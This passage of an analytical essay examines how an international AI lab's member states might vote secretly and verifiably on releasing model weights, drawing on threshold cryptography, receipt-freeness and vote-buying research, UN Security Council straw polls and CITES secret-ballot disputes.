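Changing the number of required signatures makes one of these problems better and the other worse. If five signatures were enough, 11 keyholders would have to refuse to block a valid result, but any five could act without a valid result. If the lab required 12, four keyholders could block a valid result.

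The lab can escape this trade-off if the locked machine checks the ballot before it obeys the keyholders. The machine would confirm that:

- each ballot carries a valid signature from a different member state, and all of them concern this order and no earlier one;
- each ballot comes with a valid proof that it contains 0 or 1;
- the trustees correctly decrypted the product of all the ballots, or correctly carried out the test of whether the vote passed;
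- the result meets the threshold for this kind of decision.

With these checks, five signatures would be safe, because five keyholders could do nothing without a valid result. The lab could even do without keyholders and let the machine act on the ballot alone, but it might still want a few to give people a last chance to notice a problem.

The machine must do more than the hardware Benaloh and colleagues propose for public elections. They would replace human trustees with protected processors that decrypt whatever the administrator submits and keep a signed log of each decryption. Auditors could later find an improper decryption in the log, but that would be too late for the lab, because a state that had obtained the weights could keep them.

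The lab could stop keyholders from privately decrypting a copy of the weights by giving the machine a key share required for every decryption. It could protect the ballots the same way, by giving the machine a required share of the election key and programming it to decrypt only the combined result. Even if the trustees pooled all their keys, they could not decrypt an individual vote.

The lab would then lose the weights if the machine broke down and had no backup. Benaloh and colleagues suggest dividing a key among several devices, preferably from different manufacturers, and regularly replacing all the shares so that stolen shares become useless. The lab could do the same with several machines, each checking the ballot independently.

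Whoever can change the machines' software can remove these checks, so the member states would have to inspect the first version together before anyone loaded the weights. After that, each new version could require a separate ballot, perhaps with 12 votes in favour, and the old software would check the result before installing it.

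## What the result alone reveals about each vote

Even if nobody ever opens a ballot, the result reveals some information about how each state voted. If the example lab announces that all 15 members approved a test, everyone knows every vote. A voting system can expose a government's vote in this way and still meet some definitions of ballot secrecy. *Information-Theoretically Secure Voting Without an Honest Majority* (2008) requires only that colluding voters learn no more than they would from an ideal count. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, treats a ballot as secret even if people can deduce the vote from the outcome and what they already know about other votes.

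### What a pass reveals

Suppose the lab announces only whether a request passed, and observers had thought each state equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. The 15 states can vote in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways, and at least nine vote yes in 9,949 of them. State 1 votes yes in 6,476 of those, the cases where at least eight of the other 14 also vote yes. After a pass, the chance that State 1 voted yes is 6,476 ÷ 9,949, or about 65%, up from 50%. After a failure, it is about 43%.

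The method also works for a state with known leanings. The other 14 states can vote in 16,384 ways. The request passes in 6,476 of these if State 1 votes yes and in 3,473 if it votes no, so a pass multiplies the odds that it voted yes by about 1.86. An observer who had given State 1 a 20% chance of voting yes, or odds of one to four, would raise that to 32%, so State 1 could still plausibly deny having approved the request.

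In the variant with five veto holders, a request passes only if all five vote yes, and no signature scheme can hide that. The result reveals less than before about how each of the other ten states voted, because only four of them need to vote yes. Those ten can vote in 1,024 ways, of which 848 include at least four yes votes. A given state votes yes in 466 of the 848, or about 55%.

A veto holder that refuses is better protected than one that consents. Suppose each of the five independently consents to 90% of requests, and the other ten states are certain to supply enough votes. If a request fails, the chance that a particular veto holder refused rises from 10% to about 24%. Supporters of a rejected test therefore cannot be sure which veto holders blocked it, while opponents of an approved test know that all five consented.

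### Known allies and opponents

Governments do not vote independently, and observers often know who votes with whom. The table shows how this changes what observers can infer from a measure passing when it needs nine of 15 votes and no state has a veto. Each bloc, and each state outside it, still has even odds of voting yes.

| What observers also know | Chance that each of these states voted yes | Chance for each other state |
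|---|---|---|
| Three allies always vote together | 89% | 61% |
| Seven allies always vote together | 100% | 51% |
| Two rivals always vote against each other | 50% | 67% |
| Three states have truthfully said that they refused | 0% | 78% |
| Six states have truthfully said that they refused | 0% | 100% |

Since seven allies can together block any request, a pass reveals their votes as fully as it reveals a veto holder's. The result doesn't reveal how either of the two rivals voted, because exactly one of them always votes yes.

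The last two rows show how much secrecy the other governments can lose when one announces its vote. After the sixth announcement, the votes of the remaining nine are no longer secret.

### Exact totals

If the lab publishes the number of yes votes, a count of nine means each state has a 60% chance of having voted yes, and a count of 12 means an 80% chance. Publishing a bare majority of nine hides each state's vote slightly better than announcing only that the vote passed, since in that case more than nine states may have approved.

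Lopsided votes are the main danger. If each state has a 90% chance of approving a routine request, about one vote in five will be unanimous, and the total will reveal how every state voted. In *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2023) calculated that publishing results by precinct in Maricopa County, Arizona, where about 2.09 million people voted in 2020, would reveal at least one choice of only 19 voters, all in groups that had voted unanimously. Smaller groups are more likely to be unanimous, and Germany merges any precinct with fewer than 50 votes with another. By that standard, the lab should never publish the total of a single vote. It could publish one combined total for every ten requests, although people would still know which requests had passed.

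### Weighted votes

The members might instead weight their votes, for example by how much each pays towards the lab. Suppose five states have weights of 40, 25, 18, 11 and 6. Each of the 32 ways they can vote produces a different total, so announcing the total reveals how every state voted. If the lab announces "64 in favour", the states with 40, 18 and 6 must have voted yes and the other two must have voted no.

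Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *B-Privacy*, tested this on 3,844 votes in 31 online organizations whose members vote in proportion to the cryptocurrency tokens they hold. The individual votes were public, so the researchers could pretend to know only the totals and then check their deductions. They used two methods:

- If a voter's weight exceeds the total for one option, the voter must have chosen another. They removed that voter's weight from the count and looked for the next such voter.
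- When 45 or fewer voters remained, they searched for the combinations of weights that added up to the published totals.

They identified at least one voter's choice in 81% of the votes and every choice in 29%. They recovered every choice in 90% of the votes with at most 45 participants. In the other 10%, the only obstacle was that voters with identical weights had chosen differently.

Those weights usually had 18 decimal places, so almost every combination of votes has its own total. The lab could use coarser weights, such as whole percentages. With 15 states, the 32,768 possible combinations would then share at most 101 totals, so most totals would fit many combinations. Giving several states the same weight would also help hide individual votes.

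Rounding the published total only partly hides the votes. In the five-state example, suppose the lab rounds to the nearest ten and announces 60. The true total could be 57, 58, 60 or 64, and the largest state voted yes in three of those four cases. If the lab announces 70, the total must be 65, 69 or 71, and the largest state voted yes in all three. An announcement of 100 still reveals how every state voted.

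Publishing only whether the vote passed works better, but it protects some states' votes more than others. If a request needs a total weight of more than 50, it passes in 16 of the 32 possible combinations of votes. The largest state votes yes in 14 of those 16, or 88%. The states with weights of 25, 18 and 11 each vote yes in ten, or 63%, because they have equal influence despite their different weights. The smallest state votes yes in eight, or 50%. Its weight of 6 can never change the outcome, so nobody can infer its vote from the result.

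### How much a briber gains from the total

Breckenridge and colleagues measure these leaks by how useful they are to a briber who cannot see the votes and can only make payment depend on the published result. They calculate how much voting as the briber wants raises a voter's chance of being paid. In a roll-call vote the increase is 100 percentage points, because the briber can make payment depend on the vote itself.

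At the example lab, with equal weights and even odds, the increase is about 18 points if the lab publishes only whether a request passed. This is the chance that exactly eight of the other 14 states vote yes, which makes the voter's own choice decisive. If the lab publishes the total, the increase is about 21 points. In either case, the briber would have to offer roughly five times as much as in a roll-call vote to create the same incentive. For a single vote among equal members, a briber with no other information learns little more from the exact total than from the outcome.

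Hiding the total matters more when votes have unequal weights. Kite, a system for delegating votes privately, normally publishes each option's percentage, but *Kite* (2025) suggests announcing only the winner when few delegates vote. Breckenridge and colleagues object that this hides the margin and the turnout, which they consider essential to trust. They propose announcing the true winner along with a total that has a random number added to it.

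In a simulation of bribery in 3,582 yes-or-no votes, announcing only the winner made bribery about 14 times as expensive as publishing every ballot when at least five voters would have had to switch sides to change the result. Adding noise, usually of no more than 10% of the total weight, made it at least four times as expensive in those votes. Across all the votes, the two methods made bribery only about 3 and 1.5 times as expensive, respectively, because a few large holders often decided the outcome. These figures depend on assumptions about what voters wanted, but they point to a limit on secrecy. If one state has most of the votes, anyone who knows the outcome knows how that state voted.

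### The 2026 race for UN secretary-general

The UN Security Council has almost the same rules as the lab's variant with veto holders. To win the council's recommendation for secretary-general, a candidate needs support from nine of the 15 members and no opposition from any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). The council tests candidates in straw polls, informal ballots in which members mark each candidate "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed".

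Security Council Report's *First Security Council Straw Poll on UN Secretary-General Candidates* (2026) describes the arrangements for the first poll, on 30 July. All members were to receive identical ballots. No UN staff would attend, nobody would keep an official record, and the council's president was expected to shred the papers. Denmark, Greece and Latvia had wanted to publish the results, but other members objected. Each nominating government would learn its candidate's score and the highest and lowest scores in the field, but not who received them.

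Each candidate also had a separate ballot paper. According to Security Council Report's *Power, Process and Participation* (2026), the council introduced separate papers in 2016 because the pattern of choices on a single paper listing every candidate could identify the member that filled it in. With eight candidates and three options for each, there are 6,561 possible patterns. In 2016 the members also used identical pens and folded each ballot three times.

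These precautions protected the ballots but not the totals. Under the rules for the first poll, the president was to announce the results to a room of up to 48 delegates. According to leaked figures in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the head of the UN's trade body, received ten favourable votes in the first poll, seven in the second and nine in the third. All such figures come from leaks, and the campaign group 1 for 8 Billion warns in *UN Security Council straw polls* that it cannot guarantee the accuracy of those it publishes.

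On 16 October, in the sixth poll, the permanent members used red ballots for the first time in this race. The three leading candidates each received two red votes against them, according to ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). The council then returned to identical ballots for two polls because new candidates had entered, as Xinhua's *Security Council holds 8th straw poll on candidates for next UN chief* (2026) explains. In the second, on 5 November, Grynspan had 12 votes for and three against. The total could not show whether any of the three opponents had a veto, even though she appeared close to winning.

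The red ballots returned on 20 November. Grynspan received ten votes for and four against, and two of the four came from permanent members, according to The Straits Times' *Two veto-wielding powers reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN chief in poll* (2026). With identical ballots and no other information, the chance that any given member had voted against her would have been 4 in 15, or 27%. The colours raised this to 2 in 5, or 40%, for each permanent member and lowered it to 2 in 10, or 20%, for each elected one. They also showed that she faced a veto, whereas the total alone would have left a 15% chance that all four opponents were elected members.

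Before a formal vote, the council uses coloured ballots to find out whether a candidate would face a veto. But the colours also show how many permanent members are opposed. If the council had learned only that at least one of Grynspan's four opponents was a permanent member, the chance that any given permanent member opposed her would have been about 32% instead of 40%.

Political knowledge can narrow the suspects further. In 1996, colour-coded ballots showed that one permanent member opposed Kofi Annan, and diplomats widely believed it was France. In October 2026, US officials had been making clear for weeks that they considered none of the candidates ideal, although they had not ruled out supporting one. Suspicion of one country, whether or not it is correct, also makes the others less suspect. An observer certain that the United States was one of the two permanent members that opposed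 Grynspan in November would give each of the other four a 25% chance of being the second.

The council held its tenth poll on 30 November, again with red ballots. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that Grynspan received 11 votes for and four against, and that two of the four again came from permanent members. By 4 December the council had still not recommended anyone, and António Guterres was due to leave office at the end of the month.

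### What insiders can work out

Voters can infer more than the public because they know their own votes. At the example lab without vetoes, suppose a request passes and the lab publishes only that result. A state that voted yes would give each other state a 63% chance of having voted yes, while a state that voted no would put it at 69%, because it knows that the nine or more yes votes came from the other 14. If six states that voted no tell each other how they voted, they know that all nine others voted yes. Hiding the total does not prevent this, although the six must trust each other to tell the truth.

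In a vote of 14 to one, the lone opponent knows how everyone else voted. Kuriwaki and colleagues call this kind of inference local revelation, because only people with private knowledge can make it.

In the poll of 20 November, two of the five permanent members opposed Grynspan. A permanent member that had not opposed her knew that two of the other four had, so it would estimate a 50% chance for each. One that had opposed her knew that only one of the other four had, so it would estimate 25%. If two members that had not opposed her told each other so, they would estimate 67% for each of the remaining three. If a third did the same, all three would know that the other two had opposed her. The five countries are in frequent contact, so a few frank conversations may be enough to identify both opponents.

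### Comparing one vote with the next

Repeated votes on the same question reveal who may have changed sides. Three permanent members opposed Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, on 20 November, and only one did on 30 November, so at least two had stopped opposing her. If the last opponent had also opposed her in the earlier poll, it knew that exactly two of the other four permanent members had stopped, but not which two.

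The lab could reveal how a state voted even by publishing only whether each request passed. Suppose a request fails in March, one member's government then changes, and the same request passes in April. If the other 14 states voted as before, the new government must have voted yes and its predecessor no. A country that had lobbied just one member between the votes could use the same reasoning to tell whether the pressure had worked.

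Votes on unrelated requests can reveal a state's general tendency. Suppose 14 states vote at random, and an observer wants to know whether the remaining one, State 1, always approves requests or always refuses them. A request passes about 40% of the time if State 1 always approves and 21% if it always refuses. On average, the observer would need about 35 results to find one explanation 20 times as likely as the other. With exact vote totals, about 21 votes would be enough. At two votes a week, a lab would supply that evidence within a few months. Real governments are less consistent than State 1, but observers know much more about their interests.

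### What the lab must withhold

The lab would have to keep the total from its own members as well as from the public. *Audit-or-Cast* (2026) defines a form of secrecy in which the public sees only the result, but the talliers who count the votes may learn the full total. That would not be enough if the lab's member states were the talliers. They would need the method described earlier for testing whether a vote has passed without decrypting the total.

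Separate totals for veto holders, regions or large contributors should also stay secret, because totals for smaller groups make it easier to infer how each state voted. If members need to know whether a veto blocked a request, the system should reveal only that, not how many veto holders objected. A six-month wait before anyone may resubmit a rejected request would make the two results harder to compare, since more governments might have changed their minds. The treaty would also have to discourage states from announcing their own votes, though a parliament may reasonably resent this.

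Withholding totals can conceal a false result. Kuriwaki and colleagues cite Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, in which the election board declared the incumbent the winner but withheld the polling-station counts, which showed that he had lost. The lab could publish a cryptographic proof that each result was correct, but its members would still not know whether a dangerous test had passed by one vote or by six. They might want that information when deciding how closely to supervise the test.

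Only a change in the voting rule can keep a pass from revealing that every veto holder voted yes. The Security Council lets permanent members express no opinion on a candidate, so a candidate's success proves only that none of the five objected. A lab that held a separate ballot could do the same, but a lab that required all five key shares could not. A lab could also require approval from only four of the five, along with nine votes in all. If every member were equally likely to vote yes or no, a pass would then mean that each of the five had about an 84% chance of having voted yes. Each could deny its vote with some plausibility, but none could block a request alone, and governments that insist on a veto are unlikely to accept that.

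## Whether a state can prove its vote to others

If a state can prove how it voted, withholding vote totals will not stop bribes or threats. A patron (a powerful state or other buyer that wants a particular vote) can pay only on proof, or punish any state that fails to supply it. To protect its members, the lab has to prevent each state from obtaining proof of its own vote, even if the state wants it.

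*Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections* (Tuinstra and Benaloh, 1994) pointed out that all earlier verifiable election protocols let voters carry away a receipt showing how they voted. An ordinary voting booth leaves no receipt, so a voter can claim whatever she likes about her vote. The paper proposed a protocol meant to avoid receipts, but according to *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005), other researchers later showed that it produced them too.

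### Privacy, receipts and coercion

Juels and colleagues distinguish three properties:

- An election is private if someone who only watches it learns no more about a vote than the total reveals.
- It is receipt-free if a voter cannot prove her vote even when she wants to.
- It is coercion-resistant if she can also deceive someone who gives her orders beforehand or demands her secret key.

A receipt-free system may still let a coercer make a voter submit a random ballot, which probably wastes her vote. The coercer may also forbid her from voting, or take her key and vote in her place. At the example lab, forbidding a state from voting would be especially effective, because an unused key share has the same effect as a refusal.

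Juels and colleagues test for coercion resistance with a game. A coin toss decides whether the voter hands over her real key and does not vote, or hands over a fake key and secretly votes as she wishes. The coercer then guesses which she did. The system passes if the coercer guesses at most negligibly better than someone who sees only the vote total.

Since the total alone can expose a vote, Juels and colleagues conclude that protection always depends on the coercer's uncertainty about the other voters. A coercer would be less uncertain about fifteen governments that know each other well than about a large electorate.

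### Proving a yes

In BLS threshold signing, each state normally has a public verification value, which is g raised to the power of its key share. In the small example, State 1 holds the share 10, so its value is 2¹⁰, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23. When the order hashed to 3, State 1 sent 3¹⁰, which leaves a remainder of 8. A pairing can confirm that 8 is the same power of 3 as 12 is of 2. The combiner uses this check to reject faulty parts, but a patron can use it too. Only someone with State 1's share could have computed the 8, so State 1 can give it to a patron to prove that it voted yes.

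But State 1 could compute the same 8 a week after the vote, even if it had refused to sign. Once the lab has approved a test, all 15 states can produce this evidence, so a buyer who accepts it late may be cheated by a state that refused. A careful patron would demand the partial signature before the deadline and deliver it directly to the combiner, securing the vote as well as the proof. The lab could accept partial signatures only from a delegation that logs in with its own credentials, but the patron could demand those too.

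FROST leaves better evidence of who signed. Each signer receives a list of the signers and their commitments, and anyone with this list can recompute the random part of the finished signature. A state can prove to a patron that it took part by showing the list, but this also reveals the other eight signers.

The lab could withhold the verification values, which would leave the patron nothing to check the 8 against. But if the combiner also lacked them and exactly nine parts arrived, one faulty part would spoil the signature, and nobody could tell which state had sent it. A government could therefore block a test while claiming to have supported it. If ten parts arrived and one was faulty, the combiner could leave out each in turn until a signature worked.

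Any eight members of a bloc could also recover every other state's missing verification value by combining their shares with the lab's public key, because those nine points fix the polynomial. It would be better to keep the values inside the locked machine, which could still reject faulty parts. This works against patrons with fewer than eight allies, if the states also create their shares without publishing the values.

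### Proving a no

A state that has refused has no partial signature to show. It could surrender its share before the vote, but a patron would not know whether it had kept a copy. It could ask the secretariat for a signed list of the states that approved, but that would reveal how the others voted. It could also show the log of the device that holds its share, but that would convince the patron only if no other device held the same share.

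Ring signatures make it easier for a state to prove that it voted no. A state can reveal the tag that its key produces for an order and prove that the tag is genuine. The state approved the order if and only if that tag appears among the published signatures. The lab can prevent such proofs by keeping the signatures inside the machine.

### Handing control of a key share to a patron

A patron does not need proof after the vote if it already controls what the share can sign. In *DAO Decentralization*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this kind of control in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members usually vote with blockchain tokens. They built a "Dark DAO", a program that buys votes and hides who has sold them. It pays only if the buyer gets control of the vote, and the seller can still use the key for anything else.

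The program relies on key encumbrance, which means placing a key where fixed rules limit its use. The prototype worked as follows:

1. A program inside a secure enclave created the voter's key, so the voter never saw it.
2. The voter could ask the program to sign ordinary messages, such as payments.
3. To sell a vote, the voter assigned the right to vote on one proposal to the buyer's program, and could no longer sign anything about that proposal.
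4. The buyer's program chose the vote, and the voter collected the money.

Setting up a key and selling one vote cost the voter about a third of a cent in fees.

A state could prove a no vote by creating its key share inside such an enclave. The enclave could certify that it held the only copy of the share and would not sign a certain order. The state could still switch the enclave off, so a vote buyer is guaranteed only that either it casts the vote or nobody does, as Kelkar, Babel and colleagues point out in *Complete Knowledge*. That guarantee is enough for a patron that wants a no.

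Two governments could do the same without an enclave. Suppose State 1 and its patron jointly create State 1's share of 10 so that State 1 knows only 4 and the patron knows only 6. To approve the order, State 1 computes 3⁴ ≡ 12 (mod 23) and the patron computes 3⁶ ≡ 16 (mod 23). Multiplying the two results gives 12 × 16 ≡ 8 (mod 23), the usual partial signature. The combiner would notice nothing, and State 1 could never vote yes without its patron.

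A state could try to cheat by signing an order before it gave up control of its key share. In the Austgen prototype this is impractical because each vote includes a code derived from the proposal's exact text and creation time. If the lab circulated an order's final wording early, its members would have a better chance to sign in secret, unless the patron had controlled the share since its creation.

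Control over votes can also make bribery very cheap. Austgen and colleagues describe "pivotal" bribes, which pay a large sum only if a vote is decisive. Suppose a test would cost each member of the lab $1 billion. A patron offers each state $1 million for a yes vote, and another $1 billion if that vote decides the result. Each state then does better by approving, whatever the others do. If all 15 accept, no single vote is decisive, so the patron pays $15 million for a result that costs the states $15 billion.

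In 2023, Austgen and colleagues did not consider Dark DAOs a current threat, because a few large holders dominated most of the organizations that Dark DAOs might attack. The tools have since become easier to obtain. Oasis, whose blockchain hosted the prototype, promotes encumbered keys for everyday software in *Key Encumbrance & Programmable Policies for Onchain Apps*. The article cites Liquefaction, a later design from Cornell Tech.

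### Proofs of sole control

Kelkar and colleagues propose that voters prove "complete knowledge" of their keys, meaning that they could read the whole key and use it however they liked. In one of their two methods, an enclave certifies that it will show the key to its owner on request. In the other, the voter must solve a puzzle within a time limit, using the specialized chips that mine Bitcoin. These chips accept only unencrypted input, so anyone watching the connection can learn the key from the input needed to solve the puzzle.

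If the lab demanded such a proof from every state, an enclave could no longer guarantee a no vote, because the state could read its share and sign outside the enclave. But the proof shows only that someone knows the share, and if the patron runs the chip, that may be the patron rather than the state. Kelkar and colleagues expect voters to refuse such an arrangement because the same key often controls their money. A state's key share controls no money, so a government that depends on its patron for protection might hand the share over. The proof also does not stop a state from delivering a partial signature in advance.

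Dziembowski, Faust and Lizurej (2023) pursue a similar idea called individual cryptography, which studies computations that a group cannot perform without at least one individual learning the whole secret. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (2024) builds on this so that holders who illegally reconstruct a shared secret produce evidence against themselves. These methods assume that some tasks are feasible for one fast machine but not for several distrustful parties working together. That assumption is risky when the parties are governments with large computing budgets.

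In *How to Keep a Secret*, Kiayias and Tang (2013) argue that nobody can prevent the owner of a key from building a device that uses it, only deter her. The lab could avoid this problem by giving each state a tamper-resistant device that hid the share even from the state and sent encrypted partial signatures only to the locked machine. But the states could not then prove complete knowledge, and they would have to trust the manufacturer. A patron could also station an official beside the device, unless it stayed at the lab.

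### Receipts from an encrypted ballot

A separate encrypted ballot can make the problem worse, because a state can prove a no vote as easily as a yes vote. In the earlier five-state example, State 2 voted no with the random number 5 and published (9, 2). If it reveals the 5, a patron can recompute 2⁵ and 6⁵ and get the remainders 9 and 2, so the ballot must contain a zero, which is a no vote. Yin, Zhang and colleagues identify the same weakness in most voting schemes for blockchains. The trustee-free protocols also have this weakness, since a state can reveal the secret behind its mask.

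Software could hide the random number from the voter, but *Expanding the Toolbox*, by Finogina, Herranz and Rønne, shows how a patron might still get proof. In Helios, the system that the cryptographers' association used, a voter can test the software before casting a ballot. The software commits to an encrypted ballot, which the voter either casts or has opened for inspection. An opened ballot does not count, so the voter then makes a new one.

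The patron tells the voter to post each commitment on a public blockchain. If the next block starts with a 0, the voter must open the ballot and publish its contents. If the block starts with a 1, she must cast the ballot. She cannot predict the block, so a ballot for the wrong side has a 50% chance of exposing her. A patron who wants a 90% chance of exposing a disobedient voter can use a stricter rule, under which an obedient voter needs ten attempts on average to cast a ballot.

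The locked machine could remove the receipt by re-encrypting each ballot with its own random number. State 2 would then know only part of the randomness in the published ballot. This works only if the patron cannot see the ballot on its way to the machine. Juels and colleagues note that the earlier receipt-free schemes all assumed a channel that nobody could tap.

Their own scheme needs such a channel only at registration, when each voter receives a secret credential. A voter under pressure can hand over a fake credential and vote anonymously with the real one. The talliers compare encrypted credentials with an encrypted list and discard ballots that do not match, without learning who cast them. The computation grows with the square of the number of voters but is trivial for 15 states. However, Kelkar and colleagues warn that a buyer can use an enclave to learn which credential is real.

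More recent proposals also rely on deception or cancellation. *Anamorphic E-Voting* (Michalas, 2026) lets voters hide a fake vote alongside the real one, so they can show a buyer false evidence. *Revisiting Silent Coercion* (Chaum, Carback and colleagues, 2026) considers a thief who has secretly copied a voter's credential. It argues that the voter can no longer cast the vote she intended, because the system cannot tell her from the thief, but can still nullify the vote. At the lab, nullifying the vote would defeat a patron that wanted a yes but help one that wanted a no.

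### Voting in a supervised room

Votes cast from an embassy or a ministry are hard to protect, because nobody can check who else is in the room. *TRIP* (2022), a design for registering online voters, explains that voting from an uncontrolled place normally compromises secrecy, and with it the protection against vote-buying. Public elections accept this risk to make voting easier for millions of people. The lab has only 15 voters, so it could require each delegate to vote alone in a guarded booth, without a phone or camera, on a terminal that all the states had inspected.

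The table shows what a state could prove to a patron under each design.

| Design | Proof of a yes | Proof of a no |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable signature | The published signature | A signed refusal, if the treaty provides for one |
| Private threshold signature | A partial signature delivered before the vote | Control of the share, given up before the vote |
| TAPS | Signing under the patron's supervision, or a later trace | Control of the share, given up before the vote |
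| Encrypted ballot cast from the capital | The random number | The random number |
| Ballot in a supervised room | None, if the room and terminal are secure | None, if the room and terminal are secure |

Accountable signatures do not depend on secrecy, so a state can prove its vote without undermining them. Private threshold signatures and TAPS do not stop a determined state from proving its vote if it controls its own key share. The separate ballot can prevent this, but only if delegates vote in a supervised room. The lab could instead keep all the key shares in devices in that room, but delegates would then choose yes or no on a guarded terminal, which amounts to a separate ballot.

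The booth also hides the vote from the delegate's own government and parliament, so a delegate could disobey instructions or sell the vote himself. The terminal could address this with a proof that convinces only one person, such as an auditor whom parliament appoints. The proof would establish that either the state voted yes or whoever made the proof knew the auditor's secret key. The auditor knows he did not make it, so he can conclude that the vote was yes. A patron would learn nothing from the proof, because the auditor could have made the same one even if the state had voted no.

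But if the auditor kept his key in an enclave that certified it would never make such proofs, the patron could believe them too. Kelkar and colleagues describe the same attack on messaging apps such as Signal, which are designed to keep users from proving to outsiders what someone wrote to them. So the lab would have to ask the auditors, as well as the states, to prove complete knowledge of their keys.

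## How secrecy and publicity change the way states vote

A guarded voting booth is worthwhile only if governments vote differently when nobody can see their choice. A simple calculation suggests that some would. If every other state is equally likely to vote yes or no, a state's own vote decides the example lab's result only about 18% of the time, as calculated earlier. Suppose a state expects to gain $1 billion if a test goes ahead. Voting yes is worth about $183 million to it on average. If votes are visible, a neighbour can change that vote by threatening the state with a $200 million loss for voting yes, a fifth of what it would gain from the test.

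A parliament has the same advantage, because it can punish a minister for a reckless yes vote even if the test would have passed without it. Open voting therefore gives power to anyone who can see the vote and reward or punish the voter, for good or bad purposes. The evidence on who gains most in practice is patchy.

### Three rules in the wildlife treaty

The members of CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, have argued about secret ballots for about 40 years. They meet every two or three years to decide which species need protection from trade, and need a two-thirds majority to change the lists of protected species. The rule on how a state can obtain a secret ballot for these decisions has changed twice. The counts in the table come from *History of Secret Ballots and CITES*, which favours open voting.

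| Meetings | What a secret ballot required | Secret votes |
|---|---|---|
| Five, 1976–1985 | A request from one state | 7 |
| Three, 1987–1992 | A majority in an open vote | 0 |
| Seven, 1994–2010 | A request from one state and support from ten others | 69 |

Mexico and Chile report in CITES's *Proposed Amendment to Rule 25 on Methods of Voting* (2013) that 48 of the 69 votes concerned marine subjects, such as whales, sharks and corals, and 17 concerned elephants or ivory. They say all 69 took place at six meetings, but the history places one at a seventh meeting, in 1994.

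The ease of getting a secret ballot does not by itself explain how often states in the table used one. The first rule made it easiest, yet states voted in secret only seven times in five meetings. They did so about ten times per meeting under the third rule, which required the support of 11 states. The stakes had most likely changed too. The members banned the international ivory trade in 1989, and later meetings took up valuable fish.

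The second rule did stop secret ballots altogether. Because it required both a majority and an open vote on the request, the history doesn't show which mattered more. Zimbabwe blamed the open vote. In 1994 it told the treaty's standing committee that delegations under pressure to vote one way aroused suspicion if they supported secrecy, because others assumed they meant to vote the other way. The third rule avoids this problem if ten states are willing to support a request openly, after which everyone's vote is secret.

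Members of the lab that asked for secrecy would attract the same suspicion and, in a group of 15, would be more conspicuous. The lab's treaty should therefore specify in advance which votes are secret.

### What each side says

In CITES's *Proposal to Improve Transparency of Voting during Meetings* (2013), the European Union argued that secret ballots make it impossible to tell whether governments are applying the treaty's agreed criteria for protecting a species. A lab with written safety criteria would have the same problem. Mexico and Chile added that governments are accountable to the people they serve. In 1994 the United States had argued that a delegation does not need to vote in secret because it answers to its own country.

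Supporters of secrecy worry that outsiders will put pressure on delegations. In 2000, Kenya complained about the influence of campaign groups as well as other governments. Antigua and Barbuda, Cuba, Guinea, Namibia and South Africa said in 2002 that secret ballots prevented undue pressure on delegations. More recently, Zhou, Zeng and Jin also defended secrecy as a way to protect smaller countries. China has replied to the demand for transparency by pointing out that delegates may explain their votes, but after a secret ballot a delegate can give a false account of how he voted.

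Zimbabwe itself said in 1994 that it would always publish its votes, as did Australia and the United States. So a government can support secrecy for others without wanting it for itself.

The two sides also disagree about which of them should need other states' support to get the kind of vote they want. At CITES, one state can demand a roll-call vote, but a secret ballot requires the support of 11. In *Secret Ballots* (2004), the CITES secretariat concluded that a valid request for secrecy must still take precedence, because otherwise a single objector could block every secret ballot by demanding a roll-call.

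Other environmental treaties have different rules on when states can vote by secret ballot. According to the secretariat's comments on the EU proposal, a single state can require a secret ballot under the rules of the biodiversity and climate conventions, while under the conventions on migratory species and wetlands a majority must agree to one. The EU noted that the International Whaling Commission allows secret ballots only for elections and the choice of a venue.

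### Six secret votes about secrecy

In March 2013, reformers at a CITES meeting in Bangkok tried to make secret ballots harder to obtain. The members voted six times in one morning, and China asked for and got a secret ballot each time. The table uses the totals in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 March 2013* (2013).

| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: require two-thirds to change the voting rules | 71 | 56 |
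| Colombia: raise the number of supporters from 10 to 40 | 60 | 67 |
| EU: require a simple majority for secrecy | 62 | 62 |
| United States: raise the number of supporters from 10 to 25 | 41 | 91 |
| Mexico and Chile: require support from one-third of members | 66 | 64 |
| Mexico and Chile: never decide on secrecy by secret ballot | 67 | 50 |

CITES's *Summary record of the fourth plenary session* (2013) gives Colombia's totals the other way round, with 67 in favour. The amendment needed 85 votes, so it failed on either count.

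Japan's motion, which needed only a simple majority, determined the outcome of the other votes. The secretariat had advised that a simple majority was enough to change the rules, and if the members had accepted that advice, both parts of the Mexican and Chilean proposal would have passed. In the last vote, which was held by secret ballot, most of the members who took a side wanted the choice between open and secret voting to be made by open vote.

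Secrecy also makes the results hard to interpret. The American amendment was milder than the proposal for one-third, yet it won 25 fewer votes. It would also have dropped the ban on using a secret ballot to decide whether to vote in secret, so reformers may have joined the defenders of secrecy in voting it down, but nobody can check this without a roll-call.

SSN, a network of conservation groups, complained in *Governments strike a blow against transparency* that ten supporters could still impose a secret ballot. Reformers tried again in 2016 and failed. A later working group was about evenly divided, according to CITES's *Review of the Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the Parties* (2018), and its chair proposed no change.

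CITES's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the Parties* (2022) still required only ten supporters for a secret ballot, although the treaty had grown from about 120 members in 1994 to more than 180. Under the same rules, a screen in the hall shows every state's choice after an open electronic vote, and the secretariat includes the list in the meeting's record. Open votes are therefore more visible than they were when delegates raised their hands, so the choice between an open and a secret vote matters more.

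### Secret ballots at the 2025 meeting

The members met again in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in November and December 2025. The Jakarta Post's *Wildlife trade body rejects new eel protections* (2025) called the secret ballot on eels a relatively uncommon procedure at the gathering. Secret ballots were relatively uncommon across all 46 rounds of voting, which included votes on budgets and procedural motions, but not among the votes on species.

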